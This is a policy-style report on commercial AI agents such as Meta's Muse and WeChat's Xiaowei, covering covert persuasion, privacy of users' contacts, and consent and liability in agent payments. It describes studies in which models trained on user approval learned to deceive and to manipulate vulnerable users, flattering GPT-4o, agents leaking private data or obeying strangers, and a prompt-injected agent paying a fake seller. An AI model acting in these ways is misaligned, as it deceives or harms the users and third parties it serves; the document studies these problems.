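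On average, users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They sent about as many messages as the others during the study, so a company that tracked only usage might have missed this loss of goodwill.

These results are reassuring about one kind of secret political campaign, but less so about shopping, where users often raise the subject themselves. When Ruth asks for a restaurant, she expects a recommendation, and she can act on it with one tap, before any effect has time to fade. Muse can also start conversations, although people may notice if it keeps bringing up the same seller.

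### What personal data adds

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about people makes persuasion much more effective. If it does, access to chats and a social graph would give a platform owner unusual power.

The best-known result in favour comes from a debate experiment published in 2025, again with Salvi as lead author. GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. Maier and colleagues report that it was then about 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters. This figure compares the odds that the opponent would agree more after the debate, not the number of people who changed their minds.

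Other political experiments found little or no benefit from tailoring. In one, customised messages and interactive conversations did not work much better than a single generic message. Velez and colleagues describe the effects of political microtargeting, which matches messages to each person's characteristics, as modest. In their own experiment, they asked people who already used AI to give the study's chatbot a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. Even with a good deal of personal context, the chatbot's covert arguments had little effect.

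Personal details may matter more in shopping. In the e-book experiment, the persuasive chatbots were much more likely to link a book to something the user had said if the book was sponsored. The more they favored sponsored books in this way, the more often users chose them, even after the researchers accounted for the other tactics. But the chatbots learned these details during a short conversation, so the result doesn't show how access to years of messages would change the effect.

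A platform owner can also profit from personal data by choosing an offer that fits Ruth's plans and usual budget, even if the data doesn't make the agent any better at arguing. Those details might do little to change her view of a tax, but they would help a great deal in selling her a table.

The owner could also learn from payment records how much she is willing to spend. In the flight test, the models made different recommendations to users who seemed rich and users who seemed poor, although their needs were the same.

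The social graph adds the names of people Ruth trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their persuaders were strangers, and messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An agent that writes under Ruth's name would have that advantage with Daniel. A platform owner might therefore gain more by reaching people through their friends than by writing cleverer arguments.

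Advertising could also reduce how much data users share with the agent. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey in which some users of AI assistants said that ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Ruth might stop telling the agent about her plans if she suspected that restaurants were paying to hear about them. This gives the owner a reason for restraint, but only if Ruth would find out about the payments.

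### When training rewards approval

A model can learn to manipulate people without instruction from a sponsor or anyone else. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small language model in settings that included therapy and travel booking, rewarding it when a simulated user liked its reply.

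The model learned to manipulate users anyway. When a booking failed, for example, it could please the user by claiming that it had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise and manipulate these users while mostly behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked a typical sample of conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad examples sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

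Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and the training focused more narrowly on their approval than a company's probably would. But the public encountered a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check.

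Training models to increase sales can also make them more deceptive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%.

An agent that can spend money produces more signals to train on, including completed purchases and return visits. If Tencent or Meta rewarded its model for completed orders, the model could learn which phrases make people press "Pay", whether or not they enjoy the dinner. Asking Ruth the next day would be better because she would know how the evening went, but she couldn't compare it with the $60 restaurant she never saw.

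### What nobody has measured on a live platform

None of these experiments took place inside WeChat, Muse or another service that held the participants' own messages and money, so they can't show how often people would choose a more expensive seller recommended by an agent they had used for months, or whether the agent's access to old chats would raise that rate. Months of use could make people trust the agent more, or less if some of its recommendations disappointed them. The experiments also didn't test the effect of recommendations that an agent sends to friends under its user's name.

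Platform owners are much better placed to study these effects, but their usual tests may not reveal them. Companies often show two versions of a message to different customers and keep the one that produces more bookings. *TourMart* (2026), a proposed method for auditing AI travel agents, explains that such a test can't distinguish a better match for the customer from a push towards an option that pays a higher commission, because both increase bookings. The $84 dinner would count as a success even if Ruth would have preferred the other restaurant.

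A more useful test would give a random group of users an agent whose ranking ignored what each seller pays the company. The company could compare the two groups on the prices they paid, their cancellations and their later ratings. If people with the ordinary agent paid more and were no happier, the company would have strong evidence of harmful steering, but also a commercial reason not to publish it.

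Outsiders can partly test for covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues suggest sending a chatbot the same questions over time, because covert persuasion has to appear in its answers. This would be harder with a personal agent, whose answers should differ between users. Researchers could create pairs of test accounts with the same invented history and vary only which restaurant pays a commission, but they would need the platform owner to tell them who pays.

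## Friends and contacts who never agreed

If Ruth suspects that her agent is steering her towards expensive restaurants, she can stop using it. Daniel doesn't have that option. He never installed Muse or saw its permission screens, but what he writes to Ruth can still end up in its memory.

Meta advertises this memory as a benefit because Muse can act on details that a person "only mentioned once", such as friends' dietary restrictions in the company's dinner-party example. A guest who can't eat shellfish may well be glad that the host's assistant remembers. But the assistant can use the same access to find other information about the host's friends. Ruth's inbox has Daniel's new address, her payment records suggest that he still owes her $400, and an old email explains that he fell behind after a stay in hospital. He told her each of these things for a reason, without her software in mind.

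### A page for every person

In early October 2026, researchers published some of Muse's internal instructions, which the agent shows to users who ask. *Meta’s Muse Is Collecting Information on Everyone in Your Life* (Gil, 2026) reports that one of them sets up an hourly process that creates and updates "a page for every person in the user's life". Karan Joshi, an independent safety researcher, got the instructions through the ordinary chat. Muse has invented other explanations of its behaviour, but it is unlikely to have invented these instructions, because The Future Society separately published instructions from an exported copy of a Muse virtual machine.

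The pages cover people who appear in the chats, messages and emails Muse has read, whether or not they use Muse. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that the pages record how the user met each person, what the two have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Meta did not dispute these findings. The instructions show what Meta designed Muse to do, but a particular page may contain little information or be wrong.

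A page like this can contain more than anyone told Ruth. Muse could combine the debt, the hospital stay and two declined invitations into a note that Daniel is short of money and avoids expensive places. If the note is wrong, he can't correct it, because he doesn't know it exists.

Meta's spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share", and that users can tell it to forget specific things. Ruth chose to connect her inbox, but not which of Daniel's emails would arrive in it. Daniel has no way to opt out, according to *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026).

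Daniel could ask Ruth to make Muse forget the debt, but that may not work completely either. TIME found that forgetting a fact does not necessarily erase the message where the user shared it, and that Muse has instructions not to mention this. Ruth might therefore assure Daniel in good faith that the information is gone, even if the message remains.

Some of what Muse learns also leaves the user's virtual machine. The instructions tell agents to remove names and other identifying details, then share general lessons, such as when a nudge works best. Meta says it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly between users' machines. This probably poses little risk to Daniel unless his story is unusual enough to identify him without his name. A security breach would be worse, because exposing Ruth's files would also expose Daniel's page. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's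 Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, quotes an anonymous Meta insider who said that many senior engineers thought a massive breach was inevitable, though one such remark is weak evidence of how likely a breach is.

### When one Xiaowei contacts another

WeChat has been testing "Xiaowei AI Social", a feature that gives a user's friends a say. The user's assistant contacts a friend's assistant before the two people talk. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature* (2026) lists arranging a meal, coordinating schedules and checking whether someone is interested as possible uses. The feature became known in September 2026, and Tencent has not announced a wider release.

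If Ruth wanted to have dinner with Daniel, she would tell her Xiaowei assistant, which would contact his. Once Daniel confirmed, the two assistants would exchange information, report back, and ask their users for any decisions needed. 黄 (2026) describes this sequence in *新功能！微信内测“小微AI社交”，AI替你找好友聊天、约饭* and also found that the exchange appears only in Xiaowei, not in the friends' ordinary chat.

For Daniel, this is better than an email that Muse writes in Ruth's name, because he can tell that he is dealing with an assistant and can refuse before his own assistant answers. How much his confirmation protects him depends on details that the published tests don't describe. He might see only that Ruth's assistant has asked to talk, or he might also see the purpose and a list of what his own assistant may use. If he agrees to a conversation about dinner, his Xiaowei should be able to say that he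 is free on Friday, but not that he is free because a date cancelled. Since nothing appears in the ordinary chat, neither friend would find the exchange by scrolling back through their messages.

In a hands-on trial, 字母榜's *低价值社交，请联系我的秘……agent* (2026) found that the early version sent only text, to one friend at a time, and that the assistants could pass on messages but not carry out tasks for each other. The article compares the feature to a pager because a message waits at a central relay until the recipient responds. The one-friend limit also restricts the harm, since an assistant can't easily bother several hundred people that way. But 界面新闻 reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has described a future in which users, merchants and mini-programs all have agents that communicate and complete transactions.

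In the trial, the tester also had Xiaowei read an article through the "Ask Xiaowei" button and sent the summary to someone else's Xiaowei. According to 字母榜, this works with anything the button can open. WeChat chats have the button too, so Ruth might be able to send a summary of Daniel's messages to a colleague's assistant. She could already forward a screenshot, but a summary may leave out that Daniel was writing to her, which a screenshot would show.

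字母榜 suggests that agents could make awkward conversations easier, such as those between friends who don't like to discuss money. Ruth's assistant could ask Daniel's about the $400 he owes her without embarrassing either of them. Daniel would still want to know whether Ruth or her assistant had decided to ask. 虎嗅网 points out that an agent that orders a meal is valuable if the food arrives, but one that speaks for someone uses up the trust of people who know her.

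### How often agents share the wrong thing

Researchers can use contextual integrity to test whether an agent shares appropriate information with each person. For *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues wrote out 493 privacy norms and turned each one into a short story, and then into a record of an agent's work so far, such as the emails it had read. The model being tested had to take the last step, such as writing a reply.

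In one study, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 25.7% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.7%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable. So a company can't use an agent's answers to questions about privacy to establish that it will protect private information.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran this kind of test on working websites. In each of its 246 tasks, an agent receives more personal information than it needs, to test whether it puts any of the extra information on the site. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all sometimes used details that the task didn't require. Extra instructions reduced the leaks but did not end them.

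Muse's memory most closely resembles the set-up in *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 facts each, and tasks for which some facts were necessary and others inappropriate. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the facts it should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% on a single task, but 9.6% over 40 tasks and 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, with different facts leaking on different runs. An agent that writes for Ruth every day has many more than 40 chances to reveal something it should withhold.

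Those facts were all about the user, so the test doesn't measure how well a model protects what it knows about her friends. The model might protect their information less well, because Ruth would complain if it leaked her own secrets but may never find out if it leaked her friend Daniel's.

Agents can also leak private information when they talk to each other. In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja and colleagues gave agents private information and had them work together on tasks that required compromise. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%, although their instructions explicitly told them not to. WeChat's feature can so far only pass on messages, which gives agents less opportunity to bargain in this way.

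Goel and Gurevych tested everyday office requests and found that the gap between models had become wide by 2026. The leak rates from these experiments aren't directly comparable, because some count cases and others count facts. The trade-off between preventing leaks and completing the task is more consistent. In *CIMemories*, models that leaked less also often did less of what the task needed, and models told to be careful tended to share everything or nothing. An agent that shared nothing might never tell the restaurant about Daniel's allergy.

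### Agents that obeyed other people

Once an agent writes to Ruth's friends, they can write back and ask it for things. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues examined what might happen by setting up agents with lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of a computer. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, some in good faith and some trying to cause trouble.

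The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. One refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did, including the number. Another accepted a stranger as its owner because the stranger had copied the owner's display name. In a third case, someone who wasn't the owner persuaded an agent to keep a secret, and the agent disabled its own email set-up to protect the secret. The owner lost a working mailbox, but the secret was still on the email provider's server.

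*Agents of Chaos* presents eleven selected cases, so it can't show how often agents behave like this, and the agents also resisted some attacks. Still, the forwarded email is an easy mistake to imagine outside a laboratory. Daniel might innocently ask Ruth's agent for "the whole thread about Friday", which might include what another friend wrote about him.

Daniel may have a legitimate instruction for Ruth's agent, such as "please delete what I said about the hospital", so letting only Ruth give instructions would leave him with no say. But an agent that obeys him could also obey an impostor. Passing his request to Ruth is safer, though it still leaves the decision about his medical history to her.

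### Who is responsible under European data law

Muse had launched in Britain by late November, according to *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (Manga, 2026). Britain kept its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so what Meta owes Daniel is now a practical question.

The GDPR does not apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, as Ruth does when she plans a private dinner. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same exemption in an earlier law did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public web page. The court treated her mention of a colleague's foot injury as health data, and Daniel's allergy would almost certainly count as health data too.

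Ruth's exemption doesn't cover Meta. According to the GDPR's introductory text, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for people's household use of data. Meta could argue that it merely stores Ruth's notes for her, as an email provider stores her address book, and so has only the lighter duties of a "processor". That argument is reasonable for the emails but much weaker for the hourly pages, because Meta wrote the instruction to create them, and a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" with full responsibility.

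Meta has already lost a similar argument. In 2021 Ireland's data-protection regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly because it had not properly told non-users how it handled their phone numbers, which came from its users' address books. The regulator held that WhatsApp was a controller of those numbers, and a page about someone's disputes and debts reveals far more than a phone number. WhatsApp has challenged the decision in court.

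As a controller, Meta would need a legal basis for each page. For ordinary facts, such as Daniel's address, it could claim a legitimate interest and weigh that against Daniel's interests. Health data also requires one of a short list of exceptions, which doesn't include legitimate interest. The most obvious exception is Daniel's own explicit consent, which Ruth can't give for him. Remembering a friend's allergy is perhaps the most helpful part of Meta's dinner-party example, but it may be the hardest to justify in law. A very strict reading of the law would also cause trouble for every email service that stores a message about someone's illness. Muse could be distinguished from those services because it extracts the fact and files it under Daniel's name.

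The EU's AI Act adds little protection for these contacts. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many of its main duties apply only to high-risk uses, and the EU has delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act does not adequately deal with agents that carry personal data between different parts of people's lives.

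### Combining data across services

Under Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a "gatekeeper" may not combine personal data from a core service with data from its other services, or use the data across them, unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. Gatekeepers are very large companies designated by the European Commission. They include Meta, whose core services include WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, but not Tencent. A gatekeeper can't rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. If the user refuses, the company may not ask again for the same purpose more than once within a year, which would rule out daily permission requests.

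Meta would therefore need Ruth's separate consent before feeding her WhatsApp data into any EU version of Muse. The Commission has enforced this article against Meta before, fining the company €200 million in April 2025 over the choice it gave users about personalised advertising.

The article's effect on Daniel is less clear. If he uses WhatsApp, he is also a user of a core service, and his messages to Ruth contain his personal data. Taken literally, the rule could require his consent as well as hers. But it is written as if one person were deciding about her own account, and a conversation belongs to at least two. If Daniel has never used a Meta service and only emails Ruth, he isn't a user and has to rely on the GDPR. Ruth can also forward his message to Muse herself, and Meta could then say that she had combined the data.

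### What contacts could be offered

The GDPR generally requires a controller that gets someone's data from another source to inform that person within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Meta would probably rely on that exception. In October, TIME put the number of Muse users at 4 million. If each had 150 contacts, telling all of them would take 600 million notices, and most people would soon stop reading them. A notice could also do harm by revealing to someone that Ruth had been discussing him with a friend.

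A label inside the conversation would be much less burdensome. WhatsApp could show Daniel that Ruth's agent can read their chat, just as some apps show when the other person is typing, so he would at least know before he mentioned the hospital. But the label would also tell Ruth's friends that she uses an agent, which she might prefer to keep private. And it would be unreliable when the agent reads messages another way, as Muse did with Signal notifications.

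Friends could also exclude a conversation from the agent's reach. Since April 2025, WhatsApp has offered a limited version of this, the Advanced Chat Privacy setting, which stops others in a chat from exporting it or using its messages for the app's AI features. If Daniel turned on a setting like this for Muse, Ruth's agent could no longer see the messages about the allergy or the debt, and she would have to tell it about the allergy herself. Exclusion is harder to manage in group chats. In a group of 20 where each member has an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so letting any member exclude the chat would shut agents out of most such groups. Requiring a majority would leave a single worried member unprotected. A compromise would be to hide only the objectors' messages, although the replies might still reveal what they said.

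Daniel could instead ask Meta directly not to keep a page on him. To honour the request, Meta would have to recognise him in millions of users' files under different nicknames and addresses, so it would need to hold identifying details about him, which he doesn't want. Meta's planned encryption would benefit Daniel by stopping the company from reading his page, but it would also stop the company from finding the page to delete it.

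The main advantage of limiting Muse's memory is that Daniel would not have to do anything. Muse could take his allergy into account when booking the table and delete that information after the dinner, unless Ruth chose to save it. The deletion would have to cover copies in the chat history as well as the page. Muse could also record facts a friend had stated but never guesses about his finances or quarrels. Software on Ruth's virtual machine could enforce an expiry date, but a model would probably have to distinguish stated facts from guesses, and it would make mistakes.

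Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of help with their own data. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) showed 116 Americans nine ideas for agents that manage privacy, and the three most popular all cleaned up information that people had already shared. Xu and Li didn't ask participants whether they would accept a less capable assistant to protect their friends. With a strict limit, Muse would sometimes forget details that Ruth wanted it to keep, which could be dangerous if she relied on it to remember an allergy. Before each dinner, Muse would have to ask her, or she would have to ask Daniel, whether there was anything he couldn't eat.

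## Agent payments: how consent is recorded and who bears a loss

If Muse sends Ruth's money to the wrong account, under most payment rules who bears the loss depends on whether she authorised the payment. She may have approved the exact payment or only a budget, and her bank may not know which. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank can see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

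### WeChat Pay's AgentPay Card

In June 2026 Tencent connected WorkBuddy, its agent for desktop computers, to WeChat Pay. Caixin Global's *Tencent lets AI agent make purchases through WeChat Pay* (2026) describes the first use, which was buying restaurant deals on Meituan:

1. The user asks WorkBuddy for a dinner deal nearby.
2. The agent recommends some, based on her location and preferences.
3. It starts a payment from a dedicated card in WeChat Pay, the AgentPay Card.
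4. WeChat Pay waits until she confirms the payment on her phone.
5. She redeems the deal at the restaurant.

By September the card also worked with the outside agent platforms OpenClaw and DeepSeek Harness, and could pay for more than 700 services. TechNode's *WeChat Pay expands AI AgentPay Card to DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw* (2026) reports that users still had to confirm every payment on a phone. This leaves the last step to a person, as Xiaowei does by stopping at the payment page. Because the phone is a second device, an attacker who took over the agent on Ruth's computer would still need it to complete a payment.

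The card's money is separate from the user's main WeChat Pay account, so the card's balance limits spending. A user who keeps $100 on the card could lose at most $100 through a careless confirmation.

Afterwards, Tencent can show that Ruth's phone confirmed this payment, but the confirmation doesn't prove what she told the agent. If she asked for dinner for two and the agent bought a deal for four, the payment record would look the same as if she had asked for four.

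Tencent's rival Alipay lets users approve each transaction or set a small limit within which the agent pays by itself, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alipay Launches World's First AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping*. If a user chose the limit, Alipay could prove that the user had set it, but not that they had agreed to any particular purchase.

### Link's one-time cards

Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, explains how an agent uses the wallet. For Ruth's dinner, the steps would be:

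1. The agent creates a request to spend $84 at the restaurant and explains the purchase in at least 100 characters.
2. Ruth has 30 minutes to approve or decline.
3. If she approves, Link issues a card number that works once. The agent never receives her real card number.
4. The agent enters the one-time number at the restaurant's checkout. If a $10 booking fee appears there, it has to ask her to approve the new total of $94.

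Muse can check out without a one-time card at the more than 1 million businesses that accept Link. Whether or not it uses one, it asks the user to approve the total in the chat, according to Stripe.

Stripe can therefore prove that Ruth approved the $84. It has weaker evidence of whom she meant to pay, because the agent writes the explanation she reads and, for a one-time card, also supplies the seller's name and web address. If a fake restaurant site has misled the agent, the approval request will repeat the mistake, and Ruth may approve it in good faith. With the other payment methods, Link, rather than the agent, identifies the seller, so Ruth has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

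When Stripe introduced the wallet, users had to review every request. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced plans to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent could pay without asking. Link users can now approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent. The app still logs each purchase, but if a user approved only a budget, the log doesn't show that she agreed to any particular purchase.

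Muse's purchases through Link also come with some insurance. Meta lists free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops, returns without a fee, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. This is useful if Muse orders the wrong shoes, but it would do little for a dinner, which can't be returned. The list also doesn't include money sent to the wrong recipient. American Express has announced a protection specifically for transactions carried out by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

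### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a shared format for proving what a user authorised. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. The protocol produces a record that a card company or bank can rely on when moving money, but doesn't move the money itself, according to Eco's *AP2 agent payments protocol explained*.

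In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the records of consent are called mandates. Each has a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if anyone later changes the text. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. The specification provides for two kinds of purchase.

If Ruth is present, the restaurant signs the final bill and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model. She sees the $84 total and signs the mandate, which contains a digital fingerprint of that exact bill, so her signature would not match a bill for $184.

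If the user won't be present, she signs an open mandate in advance that sets limits, such as dinner for two on Friday for up to $100, and names the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent has found a table, it signs the final bill with that key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the bill against her limits using ordinary code, which a persuasive message can't sway. The specification recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent to use the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, since an agent could otherwise turn a $100 permission into several $95 purchases. A hijacked agent might ignore that rule, so the companies receiving the mandates would have to enforce it too.

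If Ruth signed the bill, the restaurant can prove that she approved this purchase, but an open mandate proves only that she set the limits and that the agent chose something within them. That proof is stronger when the limits are more precise. If Ruth named the restaurant, a payment to anyone else should fail the check, but a dishonest restaurant might pass if she wrote only "a nice restaurant".

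| Payment method | What Ruth approves | What the record proves |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPay Card | Each payment, on her phone | Her phone confirmed this payment |
| Link, purchase by purchase | The total, with the agent's explanation | She approved this total |
| Link, with a budget | An amount the agent may spend | She approved the budget |
| AP2, user present | The merchant's final bill | She signed this bill |
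| AP2, user absent | Limits on the purchase | She signed the limits, and the agent signed the bill |

AP2 is stronger in a dispute because several companies hold signed copies, whereas Tencent and Stripe each keep their own records. But the specification allows one company to play every role, including running the trusted surface, and a platform owner that did so would again be vouching for itself. None of the methods can prove that Ruth read what she approved, and approval fatigue makes it less likely that she did.

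AP2 is meant to help payment networks establish who is liable. It leaves the decision itself to them and to the law.

### American law on unauthorised payments

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the rule that implements it, protect consumers' bank accounts, including payments by debit card. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card or password, the customer loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss. After that, she can lose up to $500. She can lose more if she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, because the bank need not refund later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

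These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if the person is a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what she allowed.

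An agent with Ruth's bank password closely resembles that co-worker, but the exclusion refers to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The bank could still argue that the agent is Ruth's tool, so she made the transfer herself, or that she gave her login to the company that runs the agent, which is an organisation. Ruth would bear the loss if either argument succeeded, so the gap in the definition may help her less than it seems to.

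Her position is much stronger if a thief steals her password from the agent and uses it himself. She never gave the thief access, and under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when someone obtained the login by fraud or robbery. Carelessness doesn't increase her liability.

Several banks have written new terms that seem to make customers bear losses involving AI agents. *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026) reports that Citi may treat transactions as authorised if an agent exposes a customer's login and a thief uses it to move money. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo says customers use outside agents at their own risk and, since 24 November, has treated an agent's actions as the customer's own. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) also reports that customers are on their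 own if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked.

The Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, and puts the burden on the bank to show that a transfer was authorised. Citi's term about thieves therefore looks hard to defend. Wells Fargo's is easier to defend for an agent's own mistakes, because Regulation E may already put that loss on the customer. Mark says nobody has settled whether the new terms can get around the regulation. The banks also tell customers to keep written proof when they withdraw an agent's access. This is good advice because the exclusion ends only when the bank has been notified.

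Regulators have so far done more to support banks' right to block agents than to clarify who bears a loss when an agent gains access. Beliūnas wrote in October that regulators were backing the banks' blocks. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that they were also examining how banks assign liability for agents and whether this is unfair. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the question of liability to reach the courts.

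Credit cards come under a different law, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cap doesn't apply if whoever used the card had "apparent authority", meaning that the cardholder made the use appear permitted. But a cardholder can also dispute a charge for something that never arrived, even if she authorised the payment. This may be the most useful right for a user whose agent has paid a dishonest seller.

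### European law on unauthorised payments

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she and her bank had agreed. If she didn't, the bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login, and all of it if she was grossly negligent. The bank's record that someone used her login does not by itself prove that she consented.

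PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer has to give two independent proofs of identity, such as her phone and her fingerprint, and the resulting code must be tied to the specific amount and payee. A phone confirmation like WeChat Pay's could fit this requirement well if it displayed the amount and payee. A budget is a poor fit because Ruth approves it before anyone knows the final price or, in many cases, the seller.

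An agent could still pay within a budget under one of the exemptions, such as the one that lets banks skip the authentication for some payments they judge to be low-risk. But if the bank doesn't require authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. European banks therefore have a financial reason to want Ruth to approve each payment.

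The outcome is less clear if Ruth gives the agent her credentials and it completes the authentication for her. PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep credentials safe, and a bank might call sharing them gross negligence. PSD2 also provides a safer route, in which a licensed company starts payments from the customer's account with her consent. If the company makes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds her first and then claims the money from the company. An agent's maker could get a licence or work with a licensed company.

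The European Parliament and the Council of the EU reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on rules to replace much of PSD2. The new rules have a long transition period, so PSD2 still applied in December 2026. Under the agreement, banks would have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, and online platforms that failed to remove fraudulent content after being told about it could owe banks money. A seller who fools an agent would usually pose as a restaurant or a shop, not as a bank, so the impersonation refund probably wouldn't help Ruth.

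### A $95 payment to the wrong recipient

Suppose Ruth lets her agent make purchases of up to $100 without asking her. She tells it to pay a deposit for a private room at the restaurant. A dishonest seller has copied the restaurant's page and changed the payment details, and the agent sends the seller $95 from her bank account.

In the United States, Ruth would probably bear the $95 loss. She gave the agent access, and the payment was within her limit. She could argue that she had authorised payments to the restaurant, not to an impostor, but under the commentary, she is liable even if the agent exceeded its authority.

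Ruth has a better argument if the page contained a prompt injection. She could say that the seller took control of the agent and so started the transfer himself, without her authority. If a court accepted this, her loss would be at most $50 as long as she reported it promptly, and the bank would bear at least $45. The argument is weaker if the agent simply paid a false bill. Regulation E generally doesn't protect people who are deceived into sending money themselves, and a bank would say that deceiving Ruth's agent is no different. It might be hard to establish which of these happened.

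In the EU, the outcome for a €95 payment depends more on whether Ruth's budget counted as consent to it. PSD2 lets a payer consent to a series of payments in advance, so the bank could argue that Ruth had agreed to every purchase under €100. Ruth could reply that she had agreed to pay a restaurant and that nobody had asked her about this payee. If she won and the bank had skipped strong authentication, it would have to refund the full €95. If she lost, the missing authentication wouldn't help her, because a payment can be authorised without it.

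| What happened | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth confirmed this payment, believing the seller was the restaurant | Ruth | Ruth |
| Ruth set a $100 budget, and the seller misled the agent | Ruth, unless a court finds that the seller started the transfer | Unsettled, because it depends on whether the budget was consent |
| A thief stole Ruth's login from the agent and sent the money himself | The bank, except for up to $50 if she reports promptly | The bank, except for up to €50, unless she was grossly negligent |

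The method of payment could change these answers. If the agent had used a credit card, Ruth could dispute the charge because she never got the room. If it had used a bank transfer in the euro area, the bank would have had to check the payee's name against the account number before sending the money, and warn of a mismatch. This check has been compulsory since October 2025. But the warning might go to the agent, which could dismiss it to finish the task.

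The seller owes Ruth the money in any case, but she would have to find him to collect it. She might also try to recover it from the company behind the agent, but Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does, and few people would go to court over $95.

An open mandate would help establish what Ruth had agreed to. If it named the restaurant, she could prove that the payment broke her instructions, and the company that failed to check it would be an obvious candidate to cover the loss. If it set only a $100 limit, it would be good evidence for the bank.

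### Banks that refuse agents

On 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them, because this was too risky for the bank and its customers. "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong, 2026). Beliūnas reports that Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab have also restricted agents since mid-October.

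The banks' immediate concern is shared passwords. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, an Axios reporter said that many customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' terms. Axios also reported that some agents had gone beyond their users' instructions, though Beliūnas cautions that its most alarming claims remain unverified.

An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, and its access can't be limited to one task. The bank also can't easily tell the customer from her agent, or the agent from a thief. Panellists quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* say that banks built their defences against human attackers, not against software using a customer's own credentials. JPMorgan Chase's *Securing agentic AI* adds that an agent can cause harm by combining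 actions that are each authorised. This is a sound case against sharing passwords, but a weaker one against agents that use a separate card or a limited connection.

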